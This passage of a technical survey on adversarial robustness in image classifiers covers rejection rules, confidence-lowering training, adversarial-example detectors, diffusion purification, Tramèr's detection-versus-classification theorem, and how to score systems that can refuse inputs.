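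The mismatch between generated and real inputs disappears when the generator is part of the system. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) uses existing verifiers to find boxes in a plan generator's latent space where every point produces a plan that satisfies a requirement, and then draws new plans only from those boxes. The proof covers every plan the system can produce, regardless of how well the generator imitates its training data. A classifier's inputs come from cameras, users and attackers, so they can't be restricted this way.

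## Does rejecting or correcting inputs far from the data solve the problem?

A classifier can refuse to label an input that looks unlike its training data, or it can move the input back towards that data before labelling it. Refusing can work well against attacks that produce inputs far from every class. It works much less well against an attacker who knows about the check, because that attacker can search for a mislabelled input that passes it.

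### Enclosing the legitimate class

Biggio and colleagues suggested such a remedy in 2013, at the end of the paper that introduced their attack. They wanted training to penalise "blind spots", regions of low data density p(x) that the classifier labels legitimate. The decision boundary would then enclose the legitimate samples tightly, and an attacker would have to imitate them. That is sometimes impossible, since a malicious PDF file has to contain a working exploit. They did not test the idea in that paper and expected it to cause more false alarms.

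The one-dimensional score from earlier, g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 5)²) + c, shows both effects. Suppose legitimate inputs are normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the attack starts at x = −0.5.

| c | Inputs labelled legitimate | Shortest change that evades | Legitimate inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Below −1.27 or above 1.27 | 0.77 | Practically none |
| +0.2 | Between 3.73 and 6.27 | 4.23 | 1.1% |
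| +0.5 | Between 4.17 and 5.83 | 4.67 | 9.6% |

Closing the boundary around the legitimate class forces the attacker to move an input more than five times as far and causes few false alarms. Tightening the boundary further increases that distance by only about 10%, but flags nearly 10% of legitimate inputs.

A fixed limit on each feature excludes more legitimate inputs as the number of features grows. If an input had 3,072 independent, normally distributed features, a limit of three standard deviations on each would exclude practically every legitimate input, because at least one feature would almost always exceed the limit. Keeping false alarms at 1% would require a limit of about 4.65 standard deviations.

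### Blind spots and imitations

Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, tried a form of enclosure on iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects people show it. A network trained on ImageNet turns each camera image into 4,096 features, which an SVM classifies. Only the SVM learns on the robot, because retraining the network would need too much computing power.

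RBF scores fall with distance from the training samples, so the researchers had the robot reject any image for which no class scores above zero. The robot can then ask a person for the label.

This rule catches blind-spot evasion, where the features of the attacked image lie far from all the training samples, but it cannot catch an image whose features lie among the training samples of another class. If an attack gives a detergent bottle the features of a cup, no boundary in that feature space separates it from real cups, so the robot would need different features to tell them apart.

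In most of the tests, the rule meant an attacker had to change the image considerably more to fool the robot as often as before. Stricter thresholds improved security further but also made the robot reject more unaltered images.

When the changes to the images were small, accuracy with the rejection rule was even higher than on clean images. This was possible only because the researchers counted rejecting an attacked image as a success. Melis and colleagues suggest that even slight changes move images into blind spots.

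Their attack also maximised the wrong class's lead over the true class instead of targeting the rule directly. This lead can grow while both scores stay below zero. With scores of −0.1 and −0.9, for example, the wrong class leads by 0.8 but the robot rejects the image. An attack that also pushed the wrong class's score above zero might have succeeded with smaller changes.

Larger changes did move images into other classes, and the network's sensitivity to adversarial changes helps explain why. A random pixel change of length 10 moved the features by 0.022 on average, while an adversarial change of the same length moved them by 2.386, over 100 times as far.

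### Training for low confidence away from the data

Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks become highly confident on sufficiently large inputs, also trained networks to be unsure away from the data. They minimise

average loss on the training images + λ · E[ max log c(u) over all u with ‖u − Z‖∞ ≤ ε ],

where Z is a random noise image and c(u) is the network's confidence in its most likely class at u. The second term is lowest when all classes get equal probability. With ε = 0, the network simply trains on noise. With ε = 0.3, every training step first runs an attack to find the point near Z where the network is most confident. They call this version adversarial confidence enhanced training, or ACET. The table gives average confidence for three CIFAR-10 networks.

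| Images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after an attack | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 test images after an attack | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

Training on noise alone was not enough, because an attack could still find inputs close to each noise image that the model classified with high confidence. ACET fixed this without raising the test error, but it had no effect on the model's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which mostly show kinds of objects that were not in the training data.

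In the last row's test, a random clean image had higher confidence than a random attacked one only 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The average of 63% can look better than this if many attacked images get very low confidence and the rest get more than clean images do. The test was a hard one, since ACET never trained on attacked photographs and the attack could change each value by 0.1, about three times the usual limit. The theorem also applies to ACET, which still reached 99.9% confidence on random static multiplied by a large enough factor. The median factor needed was 45.3, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary network.

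Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained a guarantee by building two density estimates into the classifier. One, p_in, describes the training images, and the other, p_out, describes images in general, based on a collection of 80 million small pictures. With M classes, the probability of class y becomes

p(y | x) = [ s_y(x) · p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x) / M ] / [ p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x) ],

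where s_y(x) is the network's usual softmax probability. Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and training keeps every Gaussian in p_out at least twice as wide as the widest in p_in. Far from the data, p_out therefore dominates and every class gets a probability close to 1/M.

In one dimension, let p_in and p_out be Gaussians centred at 0 with standard deviations of 1 and 2. With ten classes and λ = 1, the confidence is at most 70% at the centre and 10.4% at x = 4, whatever the network computes.

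Meinke and Hein used the formula to find a region around each of 200 noise images where their method's confidence provably stays below 11% on CIFAR-10. They then attacked other methods inside the same regions. Given a random pair of one unattacked noise image and one CIFAR-10 image, a network trained to be unsure on the collection of small pictures was more confident on the CIFAR-10 image 98.8% of the time. Yet the attack raised its confidence on all 200 noise images above its median confidence on real images. The attack never succeeded against ACET on CIFAR-10, but it succeeded on 3.5% of noise images for CIFAR-100.

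Noise is an easy case, and the method gives no useful guarantee close to realistic pictures. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) obtained guarantees around some realistic pictures with the interval bounds that verifiers use. If the bounds show that no two class scores differ by more than 1 for any input in a set, a ten-class network's confidence on that set is at most 1/(1 + 9/e), or about 23%. They train networks to lower these bounds around pictures that belong to none of the classes. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, one CIFAR-10 network's confidence provably stays below 22.7% under every change of up to 0.01 per pixel value.

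This reduced the network's accuracy only slightly. But some of the outlier pictures still showed objects from CIFAR-10's own classes, and requiring low confidence around every outlier would also have lowered confidence on real test images. For the network in the chimpanzee example, Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore enforced the bound only on the easiest 80% of the outliers in each batch.

Rashid and colleagues instead add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its score is

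w · G(x)² + b,

where G(x) holds the features in the last hidden layer, the square applies to each feature separately, and all the weights in w are positive. The other scores grow only linearly with the features. If all the features grow in proportion to s, an ordinary class might score 3s and the extra class 0.01s², so the extra class wins once s passes 300. They prove that, under a mild condition, scaling almost any input far enough makes a ReLU network choose the extra class. Closer to the data, the extra class has to learn from example outliers.

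None of these guarantees covers the usual attack on an image classifier, because they apply only near noise, near pictures of other things, or at great distances from the data. An attack limited to 8/255 starts from an image on which the network should be confident, such as a photograph of a dog, and stays close to it. Meinke and Hein's formula cannot change the label there, because it lowers the probabilities without changing their order.

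### Detectors and attacks that know about them

Che, Liu and colleagues (2019) try to detect adversarial examples directly in *Deep Verifier Networks* by training a generative model to estimate p(x | y), the density of images within each class. If an attack makes a classifier label a picture of a dog "cat", the picture still looks like a dog, so its density among cats should be low and the detector should reject it. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the detector rejected 96.4% of the house-number images shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Che and colleagues say it detects malicious attacks in the same way.

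Their argument is about the true density, but the detector uses an estimate from a neural network, and an attacker can follow that network's gradient too. Let f be the classifier and y the true label. To succeed, the attacker needs just one point in the set

{ x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) ≠ y, and the detector accepts x′ }.

The detector protects x only if it rejects every mislabelled point near x. Rejecting 99% of them is not enough if the attacker can find one of the others.

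*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* tested ten detectors with attacks designed to find such points. The general method is to minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′) ),

where ℓ is low when the classifier gives the attacker's label and ℓ_D is low when the detector accepts. One detector, by Feinman and colleagues, rejects images whose activations have a low kernel density. For this detector, ℓ_D penalised any image with a lower estimated density than the median training image. Biggio and colleagues' attack already had a similar structure in 2013, because it rewarded inputs for high density.

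The table shows three of the other detectors. The size of the change is the average Euclidean length needed to fool the classifier.

| Detector and dataset | Ordinary attacks detected | Change without the detector | Change when the attack targets the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples, MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network reading inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
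| Disagreement when neurons are switched off at random, CIFAR-10 | 95% | About 0.2 | 1.1 |

People still could not see the changes to the CIFAR-10 images. Random switching did best of the ten, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one they had not completely broken. Their first targeted attack on it failed because it used probabilities that gave poor gradients, and 60% of the attacked images were still detected. An attack using a loss computed from raw scores, averaged over several random settings, succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who had stopped after the first attack would have mistaken gradient masking for robustness.

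Ordinary attacks were enough to evade Feinman and colleagues' density detector on CIFAR-10. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example had a higher estimated density than the original photograph. This result evidently depends on the setup, since Ma and colleagues' kernel density detector did well against Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack. On MNIST, Feinman and colleagues' detector did catch ordinary attacks, and evading it raised the average change to the image from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice.

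### Moving inputs back towards the data

Purification corrects an input before it reaches the classifier. If π is the correction and f is the classifier, the full system computes f(π(x)), and an attacker can target the combination.

Carlini and Wagner found that blurring, the simplest correction, in which each pixel is averaged with its neighbours, corrected 80% of adversarial examples made without knowledge of the blur. But the blur is equivalent to one more convolutional layer, and attacks on the network with this layer included needed no larger changes than attacks on the network without it. Projecting MNIST digits onto their main principal components and back also failed to make a convolutional network more robust. PixelDefend, the correction based on PixelCNN, lost most of its benefit when the attack took it into account.

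In *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) classify an input by comparing it with generated images. They train a generator for each class, search each one for the image closest to the input, and choose the class with the closest match. If the search always found the closest image, then by the triangle inequality a change of length r would alter the distance to each class by at most r, so the label could not change if the second-closest class were more than 2r further away than the closest. But a real search may miss the closest image, and pixel distance is a crude way to compare photographs.

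More recent methods purify inputs with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. These methods add random noise to the input and then let the model remove it. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's change, so that the model restores only the natural picture. Nie and colleagues introduced a well-known version, DiffPure, in 2022.

The noise does not completely erase the attacker's change, though. Its standard deviation is 0.25 per pixel value, about eight times a change of 8/255. But an attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74 in one direction, and the noise along that direction still has a standard deviation of only 0.25. The attacked image is therefore about seven standard deviations from the original, and the two remain easy to distinguish under the noise. Any protection has to come from how the diffusion model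 and classifier respond to the noisy image.

Measuring that protection is difficult because the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps and the output is random. An attack has to average its gradient over many noise draws, or it will fit the noise in a single draw. Lee and Kim re-evaluated diffusion-based defences in 2023 and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. Testing each attacked image only once can also hide the risk from repeated attempts. If the system mislabels a given attacked image 30% of the time, a single trial will usually count as a success for the defence, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 97% chance of fooling the system at least once.

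### What a strong detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial examples is at most a factor of two easier than classifying them correctly, measured by the size of the change to the input, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust at distance ε, meaning that it labels the original input x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. One can then build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2.

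1. If the detector accepts x̂, output the label that the original system gives.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that point.

The search always finds a point, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any point it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the system correctly labels every input it accepts within that distance. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

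Conversely, rejecting any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. If the top RobustBench model really has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, the resulting detector would have at least that robust accuracy at 16/255. Its clean accuracy could be as low as 73.71%, compared with the classifier's 93.68%, because it would also reject clean images close to a decision boundary.

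Both constructions require a search that is intractable for deep networks, but they need no additional training data. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound on the number of examples needed for robustness holds regardless of the learner's computing power, so slow computation alone is unlikely to produce a large gain. Tramèr therefore uses the theorem to check whether published claims are plausible. The table compares the robust accuracy implied by the claims for some detectors with that of the best classifiers he found at half the distance.

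| Detector | Dataset and limit | Implied accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (local dimension) | MNIST, length 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, length 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, length 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | At least 66% | 79% |

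The results claimed for 12 of 14 detectors implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art, although none of the papers mentioned this. Most of the papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade them. One paper claimed 74% for an MNIST detector at a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

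Proven results are much closer to what the theorem predicts. A certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

The theorem does not disprove any particular claim, because a detector might contain a real advance. A detector could also match the best classifier's 79% at 4/255 while facing changes twice as large, which would be a useful gain. The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover an attacker who places a patch of limited size on an image. It also covers only inputs within ε of legitimate ones, and inputs farther away, such as static or a picture of a chimpanzee, may be much easier to reject.

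### Scoring a classifier that can refuse

If a system uses a detector to reject inputs, an attack must find one input that both passes the detector and fools the classifier. Tramèr's definition of robust accuracy therefore counts a test input as correct only if the system labels the clean version correctly and no allowed change makes the system accept the input and mislabel it. Rejecting a clean input counts as an error, because otherwise a system that rejected everything would score 100%.

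In a made-up example, an evaluator tests a system that combines a classifier with a detector on 1,000 clean images. The system rejects 200 of them and mislabels 40 others. An attack that targets both the classifier and the detector gets past the system on 260 of the remaining 760 images and fails on 500. An attack that ignores the detector gets past the system on only 20.

| How the evaluator counts | Calculation | Score |
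|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack, rejected clean images are errors | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |
| Targeted attack, rejected clean images left out | 500 / 800 | 62.5% |
| Targeted attack, rejected clean images are successes | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Attack ignores the detector, rejected clean images left out | 740 / 800 | 92.5% |

Papers often report only how many attacked inputs a detector catches and how many clean ones it rejects. In these cases, Tramèr estimates robust accuracy by subtracting the rates of missed attacks, false alarms and ordinary test error from 100%. A CIFAR-10 detector that missed 19% of attacks, rejected 20% of clean images and had a 5% test error therefore has a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The estimate is cautious because the same image may count towards more than one of the three rates.

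A single score treats a rejection as equally bad as a wrong label, which suits some applications better than others. iCub, for example, only has to ask a question when it rejects an image. Wang and colleagues therefore plot the error rate among accepted inputs against the share of inputs accepted. They tested an MNIST classifier on a mixture of digits and letters from other alphabets, and counted every label for a letter as an error. Even among the 5,644 images on which the classifier was most confident, 343 were letters, so no threshold could bring the error rate below 6.1%.

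The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on how common attacks are. If a million inputs include 100 attacks, a detector that rejects 5% of legitimate inputs raises about 50,000 false alarms, or at least 500 for every attack it catches. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it rejects 1% of legitimate inputs. In this example, that rate would still produce about 10,000 false alarms.
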